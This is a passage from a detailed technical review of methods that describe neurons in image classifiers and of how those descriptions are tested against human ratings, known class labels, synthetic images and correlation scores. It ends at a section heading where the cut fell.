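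A fairer test would include images that don't fit the description. For "poodles", these would be other dogs, and a strong response to them would count against the description. MAIA can run such tests with its editing tool, though it isn't required to. LINE could add them by giving each proposal close alternatives, but it would have to generate even more images. Zaigrajew and colleagues instead suggest replacing the mean activation with a score closer to measures that do better in sanity checks of evaluation methods.

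## Do the descriptions agree with human judgement and with known answers?

A method that scores its own candidate descriptions can still favour a wrong one, so researchers also check the final descriptions against outside evidence. For some neurons, the correct description is already known. For the others, people can rate a description, mark the images that fit it, or write their own. These checks rank the methods differently.

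### Output neurons

Each output neuron of an ImageNet classifier stands for one class, so the class name is its correct description. Oikarinen and Weng use a text model to turn a neuron's description and its class name into vectors, then score the description by how similar the two vectors are.

Bai and colleagues compared Describe-and-Dissect with MILAN on all the output neurons of a ResNet-50. The table also includes the scores that Oikarinen and Weng had published for CLIP-Dissect using a list of 20,000 common English words.

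| Measure | MILAN | Describe-and-Dissect | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.708 | 0.760 | 0.790 |
| Sentence-embedding similarity | 0.279 | 0.459 | 0.523 |
| BERTScore | 0.821 | 0.829 | not reported |

The gap between MILAN and Describe-and-Dissect is larger than it appears in the CLIP row, because CLIP similarity is fairly high even for unrelated texts. In a smaller test on 26 output neurons, Describe-and-Dissect had a CLIP similarity of 0.638 but a sentence-embedding similarity of only 0.14.

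Bai and colleagues left CLIP-Dissect out of their comparison because they considered it unfair that its word list can contain the right answer. That is a good reason to exclude a list of ImageNet class names, but a weaker one to exclude a general list that lacks many of them. With the general list, CLIP-Dissect did better than Describe-and-Dissect, though it had a different advantage because Oikarinen and Weng chose its matching formula partly by how well it worked on this layer. The test therefore shows that Describe-and-Dissect improves on MILAN, but not that writing a description works better than choosing a word.

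Success on output neurons may not carry over to hidden layers. An output neuron stands for one kind of thing with an English name, and its top-activating images mostly show that thing. A hidden neuron may respond to several things, or to a texture with no name. The test also makes little use of what distinguishes Describe-and-Dissect. Output neurons have no activation map to guide the cropping, and replacing full captions with single words hardly changed the score.

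CLIP-Dissect labelled 95% of this network's output neurons correctly when it could choose from the class names. Two evaluators gave its labels for hidden neurons lower average scores, 0.695 in layer 4 and 0.55 in layer 2, where 1 means that every label fits.

Oikarinen and Weng also used class names to test descriptions of neurons in the last hidden layer. For each image, they took the neuron in that layer that contributed most to the network's answer, then guessed the image's class from that neuron's description alone. CLIP-Dissect's descriptions gave the right class for 10.3% of images, Network Dissection's for 3.4% and MILAN's for 2.3%. Random guessing would give 0.1%. Even perfect descriptions would not reach 100%, because the neuron with the largest contribution often represents something other than the class.

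### Rating descriptions against the top images

Bai and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate descriptions of hidden neurons. The study covered 200 random neurons from each of four layers of ResNet-50, and 50 from each of four layers of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. Three workers assessed each neuron, giving 3,000 responses in total. Each worker saw the neuron's ten top-activating images and four descriptions, one from each method. They rated how well each description fitted most of the images, from 1 to 5, and then chose the best one.

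| Network and measure | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, average rating | 3.14 | 3.21 | 3.67 | 4.15 |
| ResNet-50, chosen as best | 12.7% | 13.3% | 23.1% | 50.9% |
| ResNet-18, average rating | 3.33 | 3.14 | 3.52 | 4.14 |
| ResNet-18, chosen as best | 12.6% | 13.3% | 19.4% | 54.7% |

The absolute ratings need careful interpretation. Randomly chosen words received 2.61 in Oikarinen and Weng's earlier study, so a rating slightly above 3 is only weak evidence that a description is good. Ratings can also shift between studies: CLIP-Dissect's labels for the same four layers of ResNet-50 averaged 3.44 in that study and 3.67 in this one. But the workers in this study compared all four descriptions side by side, and a lead of 0.48 over CLIP-Dissect is too large to dismiss as chance.

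The choice of images may explain part of the lead. Bai and colleagues showed workers ten images that their own method had selected, ranked by mean activation. They argued that their probing dataset included all the images used by the other methods. However, MILAN bases its descriptions on images ranked by maximum activation, and Network Dissection uses only Broden. If a neuron responds to a small detail, a MILAN description could fit MILAN's 15 images but not the ten shown to workers. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that ranking by the maximum would probably have been better for MILAN. They also did not highlight the active regions, although MILAN describes only those regions.

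Because the workers saw only top-activating images, they could not tell whether a description was too broad or too narrow for the neuron's other responses. In the example task that Bai and colleagues published, the options were "blinds", "grid", "Red and white colored objects" and "monochrome patterns". "Monochrome patterns" would fit ten pictures of black-and-white blinds as well as ten of black-and-white grids, so workers could not tell from the pictures if it was too general.

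Bai and colleagues excluded about a quarter of the responses from their results. They kept a response only if the description the worker chose as best was also among those the worker had rated highest. This left 1,744 of 2,400 responses for ResNet-50 and 443 of 600 for ResNet-18.

The rule removes only some careless answers. A worker who clicked at random would pass 36% of the time, and one who gave all four descriptions the same rating would always pass. If random clicking caused all the failures, about a fifth of the remaining responses would be random too. Random answers bring the four methods' ratings closer together, so they cannot explain Describe-and-Dissect's lead.

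Bai and colleagues write that such results "should be taken with a grain of salt". They point out that the pooling rule, the probing dataset and the highlighting all affect what raters see, and that no single choice is fair to every method.

### Why "depictions" beats every method

Bai and colleagues tried using MILANNOTATIONS, the human descriptions used to train MILAN, as an answer key for 103 hidden neurons in ResNet-152. They included only neurons for which at least two of the three human descriptions had a CLIP similarity above 0.81. They tested three methods and also tried giving every neuron the description "depictions".

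| Average similarity to the human descriptions | CLIP-Dissect | MILAN | Describe-and-Dissect | "depictions" | Human descriptions, compared with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.739 | 0.770 | 0.777 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Sentence embedding | 0.197 | 0.139 | 0.109 | 0.250 | 0.122 |
| BERTScore | 0.837 | 0.847 | 0.849 | 0.854 | 0.848 |

"Depictions" scored higher than all three methods on every measure, although it contains no information about any neuron. The only exception was layer 4, where Describe-and-Dissect scored slightly higher on two of the three measures.

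This can happen because the annotators disagree. Suppose three people describe a neuron in unrelated ways, so that the vectors of their descriptions are at right angles. A description identical to the first person's has similarities of 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.33. A vague description whose vector lies midway between all three has a similarity of 0.58 to each, so its average is higher even though it doesn't closely match any of them.

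A person's description would probably also have scored lower than "depictions" on sentence-embedding similarity, because the human descriptions were less similar to one another (0.122) than to "depictions" (0.250). The ranking of the real methods also depends on the measure. Describe-and-Dissect ranks first with CLIP and BERTScore but last with sentence embeddings, where CLIP-Dissect ranks first.

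Bai and colleagues conclude that MILANNOTATIONS is too unreliable for comparing methods. The individual descriptions may still be right. For example, one worker linked an AlexNet neuron to whiskers and another linked it to radiating lines. These could both be sensible descriptions of the same pictures, but a text model would give them a low similarity score. The artificial neurons used to test MAIA avoid this problem because their designers decided what each one responds to, but real hidden neurons have no such predefined answer.

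### Having people label images instead

People can also label which images match a description, rather than judge the description itself. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the final version of *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, does this with images from a neuron's whole range of activations. In each task, a worker sees 15 images and an instruction such as "Select all the images that contain: ground beetle". The researchers then correlate these labels with the neuron's activations. A description that fits all the top-activating images still scores badly if many other matching images don't activate the neuron.

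Labelling every image would be too expensive. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images and each label costs $0.004, so three labels per image would cost $600 for one description of one neuron. A small random sample is affordable but usually misses rare concepts. Each ImageNet class has only 50 images in the set, so a random sample of 180 has an 84% chance of containing no images from a given class.

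To choose more useful images, Oikarinen and colleagues first use SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to estimate how likely each image is to show the concept. They then pick images mostly in proportion to

$$|\bar a(x)\,\hat c(x)|$$

where $\bar a(x)$ is the neuron's activation for image *x* and $\hat c(x)$ is SigLIP's estimate. Both are standardised, which means subtracting the average over all images and dividing by the standard deviation. The product is largest for images that probably show the concept and have an activation far from the average, whether high or low. The remaining fifth of the sampling probability is spread evenly, so every image has some chance of being picked.

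A sample chosen this way does not represent the whole dataset, so each image receives a weight of *p(x)/q(x)*, where *p(x)* is its probability under random sampling and *q(x)* is the probability actually used. An image made 100 times as likely to be picked counts for one hundredth as much. This technique, called importance sampling, gives estimates that vary less from one sample to the next.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the sampling method on the 2,048 neurons in layer 4 of a ResNet-50, using ImageNet's labels as the correct answers. With 180 images, the average error in the correlation fell from 67.7% of its true value under random sampling to 8.9% for the 1,059 neurons whose concepts SigLIP recognised almost perfectly. For the 217 neurons whose concepts SigLIP could barely recognise, it fell only from 27.1% to 26.8%. Bad estimates from SigLIP therefore removed nearly all of the benefit,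 but did no harm on average.

### Combining unreliable labels

Workers also make mistakes. In the first version of the paper, Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that workers gave the wrong label about 13% of the time, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". If 50 of 50,000 images show a concept, a worker with this error rate would correctly select about 44 of those 50 and wrongly select about 6,500 others.

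Asking three workers and taking the majority vote helps, but it ignores how rare the concept is. Bayes' rule can take this into account. If *a* of three workers say that the concept is present, each worker has an error rate η, and the probability before anyone votes is π, then

$$P(\text{present}) = \frac{\pi(1-\eta)^a\eta^{3-a}}{\pi(1-\eta)^a\eta^{3-a} + (1-\pi)\eta^a(1-\eta)^{3-a}}$$

The researchers set π either to 0.05 for every image or to SigLIP's estimate for each image. The table shows the results for an error rate of 13%, with two possible SigLIP estimates.

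| Yes votes out of three | Majority vote | π = 0.05 for every image | SigLIP estimate of 0.5 | SigLIP estimate of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.23 |

Two yes votes are weak evidence for a rare concept, so the probability is only 0.26 when π is 0.05. The last column shows a risk of using SigLIP. If SigLIP gives the concept a probability near zero, even three yes votes raise the probability to only 0.23.

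Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that importance sampling cuts labelling costs by a factor of about 15 compared with random sampling, and that the Bayesian method cuts the number of ratings needed by a factor of about 3. Their main study used 180 images and three workers per image, which cost $2.16 per description, or $2,160 for 1,000 descriptions. If the two savings multiply, the same accuracy would have cost nearly $100,000 without these methods. They expected an average error in the correlations of about 20% with SigLIP's estimates and 25% without them.

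SigLIP alone, without any human labels, was about as accurate as 800 human labels per description. The main study collected 540, so human labels alone would probably have been less accurate than SigLIP alone. Combining the two worked best with that number of labels. But this comparison used ImageNet classes, and SigLIP might do worse with a vague phrase such as "colorful festive settings".

### Which methods did best?

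The main study covered 100 random neurons from layer 4 of a ResNet-50 and 100 from a late layer of a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet. It left out MILAN and Network Dissection because they had done too poorly in an earlier automated comparison. Oikarinen and colleagues tested four methods already described, plus Linear Explanations, a 2024 method by Oikarinen and Weng. Linear Explanations describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts from a fixed list, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". In this study it could use only one concept per neuron, which it chose using SigLIP.

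| Network and way of combining labels | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect | MAIA | Linear Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, majority vote | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.083 | 0.122 |
| ResNet-50, π = 0.05 | 0.102 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.088 | 0.126 |
| ResNet-50, SigLIP estimates | 0.136 | 0.147 | 0.118 | 0.099 | 0.180 |
| Transformer, majority vote | 0.104 | 0.075 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.121 |
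| Transformer, π = 0.05 | 0.093 | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.056 | 0.102 |
| Transformer, SigLIP estimates | 0.157 | 0.117 | 0.090 | 0.126 | 0.245 |
| Average of all six | 0.115 | 0.100 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.149 |

Linear Explanations came first in every row, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect depends heavily on SigLIP's estimates. On the transformer, the lead was 0.088 with those estimates and only 0.008 with π = 0.05. Without SigLIP's estimates, the difference was not statistically significant for either network. Since Linear Explanations also used SigLIP to choose its concepts, SigLIP's mistakes could improve the method's score. Its lead over INVERT, Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA is better supported, because it was significant even without SigLIP's estimates.

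The order of the other methods is less certain. MAIA came third in the first version's smaller study, which used 90 images and two workers per image, but last in the final version.

Describe-and-Dissect did much worse here than in its own study, where workers chose its descriptions as best more than twice as often as CLIP-Dissect's. In layer 4 of ResNet-50, the two methods had almost the same correlation without SigLIP's estimates, and CLIP-Dissect did better on the transformer. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that methods based on language models rely too much on the strongest activations and so write descriptions that are too specific. They also found that the quality of these descriptions varied more from neuron to neuron. However, the two studies differed in that the new one ran Describe-and-Dissect with Llama 3.1 8B instead of GPT-3.5, and the original also covered three earlier layers.

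More computation did not lead to better descriptions in this test. For all 2,048 neurons in layer 4 of ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect would take about 5 minutes, Describe-and-Dissect about 55 hours and MAIA about 255 hours. MAIA's 200 descriptions also cost about $181 in GPT-4o fees, partly because about 30 neurons had no description after the first run. Its descriptions were sometimes the best of the five, as with "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature" for one ResNet-50 neuron, but it also gave answers such as "Undetermined Selectivity".

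The average correlations are all low, perhaps partly because some neurons respond to more than one concept. One ResNet-50 neuron responded to both trains and invertebrates, so no single concept could predict its activations well. Several neurons in the transformer had correlations above 0.5, including one that seemed to respond only to ibex and mountain goats. When Linear Explanations could combine several concepts, its correlation in the automated comparison rose from 0.241 to 0.377 for ResNet-50 and from 0.297 to 0.349 for the transformer.

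Noisy labels probably lowered the scores too. The researchers measured agreement between labellers with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In the trial with clear concepts it was 0.395, or 0.774 when three of the researchers labelled images themselves. It was only 0.274 for ResNet-50 and 0.191 for the transformer, so the 13% error rate from the clear concepts is probably too low for many of the real descriptions. Noisier labels may put free-form descriptions at a disadvantage, since it is easier to decide whether a picture contains a ground beetle than whether it shows a festive setting.

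Oikarinen and colleagues warn that the ranking might change for other layers or networks. They expect Network Dissection to do better in early layers or on networks trained on Places365, because Broden's labels suit these better. They also think methods based on language models might do better on sparse autoencoder features, which usually respond to fewer unrelated things.

A further test used known class names instead of human raters. For each class in three other datasets, the researchers found the neuron in layer 4 of ResNet-50 whose description was closest in meaning to the class name. They then used the AUC to measure how well the neuron's activations separated that class from the others. Bai and colleagues had introduced this test to compare Describe-and-Dissect with MILAN, whose AUC was between 0.59 and 0.65.

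| Dataset | Linear Explanations | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.787 | 0.763 | 0.751 | 0.697 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.733 | 0.723 |
| Places365 | 0.727 | 0.726 | 0.679 | 0.692 |

Linear Explanations again came first, although it led CLIP-Dissect by only 0.001 on Places365. Describe-and-Dissect was last on both CIFAR datasets, but it did better than INVERT on Places365.

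## How can a description be checked against the neuron's own activations?

If a neuron responds to polka dots, pictures of polka dots should activate it more than other pictures do. Researchers can test this without human raters by generating pictures that match the description, or by having a model such as SigLIP estimate which existing photographs match it. The two approaches can rank the same description methods differently, partly because only one of them can detect a description that is too narrow.

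### CoSy: testing a description on synthetic images

*CoSy* (2024) presents a test that works for any phrase an image generator can draw. The name is short for Concept Synthesis, and the test has three steps:

1. Stable Diffusion XL makes 50 images from the description. The prompt for objects is "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the description, and for scenes it is "photo of".
2. The network processes these images and a control set of natural photographs, usually the validation images of its own training dataset. The neuron's activation is the mean of its activation map.
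3. Two scores, AUC and MAD, compare the activations for the synthetic images with those for the controls.

If the *n* control images have activations $a_i$ and the *m* synthetic images have activations $b_j$, the scores are

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[a_i < b_j] \qquad\qquad \mathrm{MAD} = \frac{\bar b - \bar a}{s_a}$$

The AUC is the share of synthetic-control pairs in which the synthetic image has the higher activation. The mean activation difference (MAD) is the gap between the two groups' average activations, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations, $s_a$.

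Suppose four synthetic images have activations of 9, 7, 6.5 and 2.5, and five controls have 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first three synthetic images beat all five controls, and the last beats three. That makes 18 of the 20 pairs, so the AUC is 0.90. The averages are 6.25 and 2, and the standard deviation of the controls is 1.58, so MAD is 4.25 / 1.58, or about 2.7. (It would be 3.0 if one divided by *n* instead of *n* − 1 in the standard deviation. With thousands of controls, this makes no difference.)

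The two scores can disagree because AUC depends only on the order of the activations, while MAD also depends on how far apart they are. If another description produced four images that all had an activation of 4.5, its AUC would be a perfect 1, but its MAD would be only 1.6.

### Does the test give the right answers?

A network might respond to synthetic images differently than to photographs, so the researchers compared the two for 50 output neurons in each of four ImageNet networks. Synthetic images of a neuron's class usually activated the neuron slightly more than photographs of that class did. The wording of the prompt made little difference, as long as the prompt did not ask for a painting.

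Output neurons have a known correct description, so the researchers could also compare the scores of right and wrong descriptions. The average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 with the right class name and 0.44 to 0.49 with a random one. The average MAD was between 6.5 and 13.1 with the right name and close to 0 with a random one. The AUC varied a lot between individual random names, with a standard deviation of more than 0.2, so an AUC of 0.7 for a single neuron is weak evidence that its description is right.

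Changing the generator's random seed hardly affected the AUC, which averaged above 0.99 over ten seeds for each of six classes. But Zaigrajew and colleagues note that the published software reuses images it has already made and does not reset the seed between descriptions. Testing the same descriptions in a different order can therefore change the scores.

These results show that CoSy can distinguish a correct description from an unrelated one. In practice, researchers more often have to choose between similar descriptions, such as "terrier", "dog" and "pet", which is much harder.

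### What CoSy found about the methods

*CoSy* compares MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT on 50 neurons from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. MILAN's average AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.65, so its descriptions often did little better than random ones. CLIP-Dissect scored between 0.78 and 0.95, and INVERT between 0.73 and 0.96.

INVERT had the highest AUC in four of the six networks and tied with CLIP-Dissect in a fifth, but it had an advantage because it chooses its labels by AUC. CLIP-Dissect had the higher MAD in five of the six.

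MILAN's scores may be low partly because Stable Diffusion can hardly draw some of MILAN's descriptions, such as "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing". The researchers reply that a description should be understandable to people in the first place. This is a fair criticism of "nothing", but "white areas" is understandable and may be correct for a neuron in an early layer.

Scores also tended to fall in earlier layers. The researchers tested layers 1 to 4 and the output layer of a ResNet18, adding FALCON to the comparison. MILAN and FALCON had an AUC of about 0.5. Some neurons they inspected in layer 2 seemed to respond to simple patterns, but the methods generally described something more complex.

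FALCON's result in the main comparison needs careful interpretation because most of its descriptions were for neurons it would normally have skipped. With its original settings, it would describe only 27 neurons across the three layers where it worked at all, so the researchers removed its selection limits to get 50 neurons per layer. It also scored low on the 27 neurons it accepted.

### A description can be too narrow and still score perfectly

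Suppose a neuron outputs 5 for every car and 0 for everything else, and 2% of the control photographs show cars. Images generated from "car" and from "red sports car" all have an activation of 5, which is higher than the activations of the 98% of controls without cars and equal to those of the rest. Both descriptions therefore have an AUC of 0.98 and a MAD of about 7. If no control showed a car, both would have a perfect AUC of 1.

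"Red sports car" is a poor description of this neuron because it leaves out nearly all the cars that activate it. CoSy cannot detect this, because it only generates images that fit the description. The control photographs include blue vans and yellow taxis that strongly activate the neuron, but CoSy does not use the photographs' content. If the neuron responded slightly more to sports cars than to other cars, the narrow description would get a higher MAD than a broader one.

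An overly broad description is easier to detect. Images generated from "vehicle" would include boats and bicycles, which do not activate the neuron, so both scores would fall.

### Predicting activations on ordinary photographs

Detecting a narrow description requires knowing which natural photographs fit it. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) use a model to estimate this in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*. They adapted the idea from work on language models, where predicting a neuron's activations from its description is called simulation.

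Their simulator is a large version of SigLIP. The predicted activation for image *x* and description *t* is the probability that the image shows what the description names:

$$P(t \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(\alpha\, E_T(t)\cdot E_I(x) + \alpha\beta\bigr)$$

Here $E_T(t)$ and $E_I(x)$ are the text and image vectors, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Oikarinen and Weng set α and β by fitting the probabilities to ImageNet's labels, including broader categories such as "dog" for each breed. Each concept gets its own probability, so "dog" and "sofa" can both have high probabilities for the same photograph.

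The correlation score is the Pearson correlation between these probabilities and the neuron's activations. For ImageNet networks, Oikarinen and Weng calculated it on 10,000 photographs that they had kept out of the search for descriptions.

In the car example, suppose that four of the ten photographs show cars and that SigLIP recognises everything correctly. "Car" then has a correlation of 1. If only one of the four cars is a red sports car, "red sports car" has a correlation of 0.41. If eight of the ten photographs show vehicles, "vehicle" also has a correlation of 0.41. This score therefore falls both when a description is too narrow and when it is too broad.

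For the second-to-last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.187 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.124 for Network Dissection and 0.092 for MILAN. CoSy also found that MILAN does worse than CLIP-Dissect. But even a correlation of 0.187 means the description accounts for only about 3.5% of the variation in the neuron's activations.

Oikarinen and Weng also replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones, suitably scaled, and measured how much this changed the network's errors. A perfect prediction would score 1, and always using the neuron's average activation would score 0. CLIP-Dissect scored 0.022, Network Dissection 0.017 and MILAN 0.014, so for these neurons, predictions based on the descriptions were barely better than using the average.

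SigLIP's mistakes can lower the correlation score of a correct description. For example, Oikarinen and Weng suspect that SigLIP has trouble with "leporid", the zoological term for rabbits and hares. A neuron correctly labeled "leporid" could therefore get a low score. They recommend using one model to write or choose descriptions and a different one to test them, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

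### Changing the labels to test the scores

Scores can also be tested by making a correct description worse on purpose and checking whether the score falls. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, did this for 18 scores. They started with a neuron's correct concept and a list of which images show it, and changed the list in two ways:

- In the Missing Labels Test, they removed each positive label with a probability of one half. This imitates a description that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats.
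- In the Extra Labels Test, they added positive labels to random images until there were about twice as many. This imitates a description that is too broad, such as "animals" for a neuron that responds only to dogs.

The table shows the scores for an ideal neuron that outputs 1 for every image of its concept and 0 for the rest. The example uses 50,000 images, with the concept appearing in either 5,000 or 50 of them. Ties count as half in the AUC. MAD is the simpler form that Oikarinen and colleagues tested, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With the correct labels, all the scores are 1.

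| Score | Half the labels removed, 5,000 images | Half the labels removed, 50 images | Labels doubled, 5,000 images | Labels doubled, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, as in CoSy | 0.974 | 0.9997 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| MAD, not divided | 0.947 | 0.9995 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

With the rare concept, removing half the labels hardly changes AUC or MAD. The 25 images that lose their labels are grouped with nearly 50,000 images that do not show the concept, so their high activations barely affect the comparison. Tests of neuron descriptions often involve concepts this rare, because each ImageNet class has only 50 validation images.

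Oikarinen and colleagues counted a score as sensitive to a change if it fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. To pass, a score had to fall by that much for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, whether the neurons were real or simulated. Five scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and AUPRC. F1 combines precision, the share of matching images that activate the neuron, with recall. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, also combines the two, but without fixing a threshold for what counts as active.

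When half the labels were removed, CoSy's version of the AUC fell for only 53% of real neurons and MAD for 60%, while the correlation fell for 99%. Recall, which corresponds to asking people whether a description fits the top-activating images, never fell when the labels were doubled.

The choice of images matters as well as the formula. To save work, some studies of language models calculate the correlation on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs. When Oikarinen and colleagues tried this with 25 of each, the correlation no longer passed the Extra Labels Test. With so many top-activating inputs, the correlation behaves more like recall.

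They also argue that synthetic images alone cannot solve the problem of narrow descriptions. Only the generated images come with a label, so there is no way to tell how many of the controls also fit the description. SigLIP could label the controls, but CoSy would then be close to the correlation test.

The two tests are better for ruling scores out than for choosing among those that pass. Cosine similarity, for example, passes both but depends heavily on a neuron's average activation. Another experiment used neurons with known concepts to measure how well each score ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation did best at 0.877, compared with 0.757 for CoSy's AUC and 0.695 for MAD. F1 and IoU reached 0.814, only slightly above precision at 0.804, which had failed the Missing Labels Test.

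### Using a described neuron as a classifier

Bai and colleagues introduced a test that uses a neuron as a classifier. For an unseen class from another dataset, the test selects the neuron whose description best matches the class and uses AUC to measure how well that neuron's activation separates the class from the others. It requires neither a generator nor a simulator.

This check uses real images with complete labels, but whether it can detect that a description is too narrow depends on the number of classes. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. Suppose a neuron responds equally to all animals, but its description is "deer". Deer images tie with those of the other five animals and beat those of the four vehicles, so the AUC is only 0.72. Five of CIFAR-100's 100 classes are flowers, so a neuron that responds equally to all flowers but has the description "rose" would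 have an AUC of 0.98.

The test also covers few neurons, at most ten on CIFAR-10, since it uses only the one that best matches each class. A low AUC does not necessarily mean that a description is wrong, because the layer may have no neuron for that class. The classes are also more familiar to the network than "unseen" suggests, since a network trained on ImageNet has already learned to recognise many breeds of dog. Scores of about 0.7 on CIFAR-10, such as Describe-and-Dissect's, are therefore hard to interpret on their own.

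### Removing the named object

If "volcano" is a correct description of a neuron, removing the volcano from a photograph should lower the neuron's activation. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested LINE's descriptions this way on neurons in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on Places365. They used an image-editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit, to remove the described object from photographs, and compared the neuron's activation before and after.

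For neurons described as "volcano" and "steam train", the activation dropped almost to zero. Removing or altering a barometer also lowered the activation of the neuron described as "barometer". Such a drop is stronger evidence for a description than a set of matching photographs, because the edit leaves most of the scene unchanged.

However, the editing model sometimes left the object in place or changed other parts of the picture. In one of six photographs for another neuron, the activation rose after the edit. Some edited images had a different resolution from the originals, which may have lowered activations even if the object was irrelevant. Zaigrajew and colleagues noticed this problem when they tried to run the test on more images, and they conclude that a person still has to inspect the results. They show examples but do not report how often the test succeeds.

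To help separate these effects, one could run a control edit, in which the same model removes a different object of similar size or returns the picture unchanged, and measure how much the activation falls. Even then, a successful removal would not show that "volcano" is the right word, because removing a volcano also removes a mountain and perhaps some smoke, and the neuron might respond to either of those. The test would also fail to show that "red sports car" is too narrow a description for a neuron that responds to all cars, since removing the sports car would lower that neuron's activation too.

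### Two rankings of the same methods

Zaigrajew and colleagues used CoSy and the correlation score to compare LINE, which revises its descriptions over several rounds, with three single-pass methods. They tested 100 neurons in each of six networks, two of them transformers and four convolutional. The averages below for the four convolutional networks are calculated from their separate results.

| Networks | Score | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
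|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | AUC | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| All six | MAD | 3.71 | 2.74 | 1.81 | 2.06 |
| All six | Correlation | 0.047 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| Four convolutional | AUC | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Four convolutional | MAD | 4.52 | 3.58 | 2.22 | 2.82 |
| Four convolutional | Correlation | 0.056 | 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.058 |

Describe-and-Dissect has the lowest AUC but a much higher correlation than CLIP-Dissect and INVERT. Its descriptions are often broad, such as "various perched creatures", and an image generator could draw many such creatures that do not activate the neuron. This lowers the AUC, while a narrower description may miss part of what the neuron responds to with no drop in AUC. The correlation falls in both cases, so it does not favor narrow descriptions. Zaigrajew and colleagues also found that a neuron's AUC and MAD were only weakly related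 to its correlation.

The averages for all six networks are unfair to Describe-and-Dissect because a bug in its published software affects how it crops images for transformers. Zaigrajew and colleagues found the bug but kept the affected results in the table. They do not expect a fix to close the gap with LINE, given how the method did on convolutional networks. This is reasonable for the AUC, where LINE is still well ahead on those networks, but the correlations are nearly equal, at 0.058 for Describe-and-Dissect and 0.056 for LINE. LINE did better on the two networks trained on ImageNet and Describe-and-Dissect on the two trained on Places365, possibly because LINE begins its search with ImageNet class names, which mostly name objects.

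### Why are the correlations so low?

The original table prints correlations multiplied by ten, so LINE's overall value of 0.47 means a correlation of 0.047. With a correlation that low, a description accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in a neuron's activations. Even LINE's best average, 0.081 for the ImageNet ResNet-50, accounts for less than 1%. The table can still show which methods give better descriptions on average, but none of them comes close to predicting a typical neuron's activations.

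Some of this may be due to how the researchers calculated the score. Zaigrajew and colleagues report a correlation of 0.033 for CLIP-Dissect on the ImageNet ResNet-50, while Oikarinen and Weng found 0.187 for the same layer. Both groups used the same version of SigLIP, but Zaigrajew and colleagues describe correlating activations with the similarity between each image and the label, and they do not mention converting this similarity into a calibrated probability.

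That step could matter a lot for a rare concept. A photograph of a dog on grass is probably more similar to the word "hare" than a photograph of an aeroplane is, but the probability of a hare should be near zero for both. If 49,950 of 50,000 photographs show no hare, irrelevant differences like this can easily hide the effect of the 50 that do. Using similarities might also favour broad descriptions, which would help Describe-and-Dissect. This is only a possible explanation, since the two studies may also have used different word lists and samples of neurons.

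The crowdsourced study by Oikarinen and colleagues found Describe-and-Dissect no better than CLIP-Dissect in the same layer, which is another reason not to rely on the exact order.

### Does LINE have an unfair advantage?

LINE and CoSy both use Stable Diffusion XL, so LINE may find phrases that suit this generator. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested this by switching LINE's generator to FLUX and leaving CoSy's unchanged. LINE's overall AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93, and its MAD from 3.71 to 3.41. The correlation, which involves no synthetic images, stayed almost the same. The shared generator therefore explains only a small part of LINE's lead.

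LINE also has an advantage under CoSy because it keeps the phrase whose synthetic images activate the neuron most, which is nearly what CoSy measures. Changing the generator does not remove this overlap. INVERT had a similar advantage in the original CoSy comparison.

The methods' word lists may matter more. *CoSy* added the class names of each network's training dataset to CLIP-Dissect's list of common English words. Zaigrajew and colleagues removed them for fairness, but LINE still starts with the ImageNet class names. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect had an AUC of 0.95 with the class names and 0.87 without them, while LINE had 0.97. These figures come from different samples of neurons, but they suggest that much of LINE's lead on this network depends on the words available to each method.

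A similar question applies to INVERT. Zaigrajew and colleagues state that it used the same ImageNet class names as LINE, but in their examples its labels are broader categories such as "leporid", "anseriform bird" and "white goods". If INVERT could choose only from such categories, it could not have labelled a neuron "hare", even if that was the best description. Unusual words such as "leporid" would also lower INVERT's correlation if SigLIP represents them poorly.

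### The dispute over cropping

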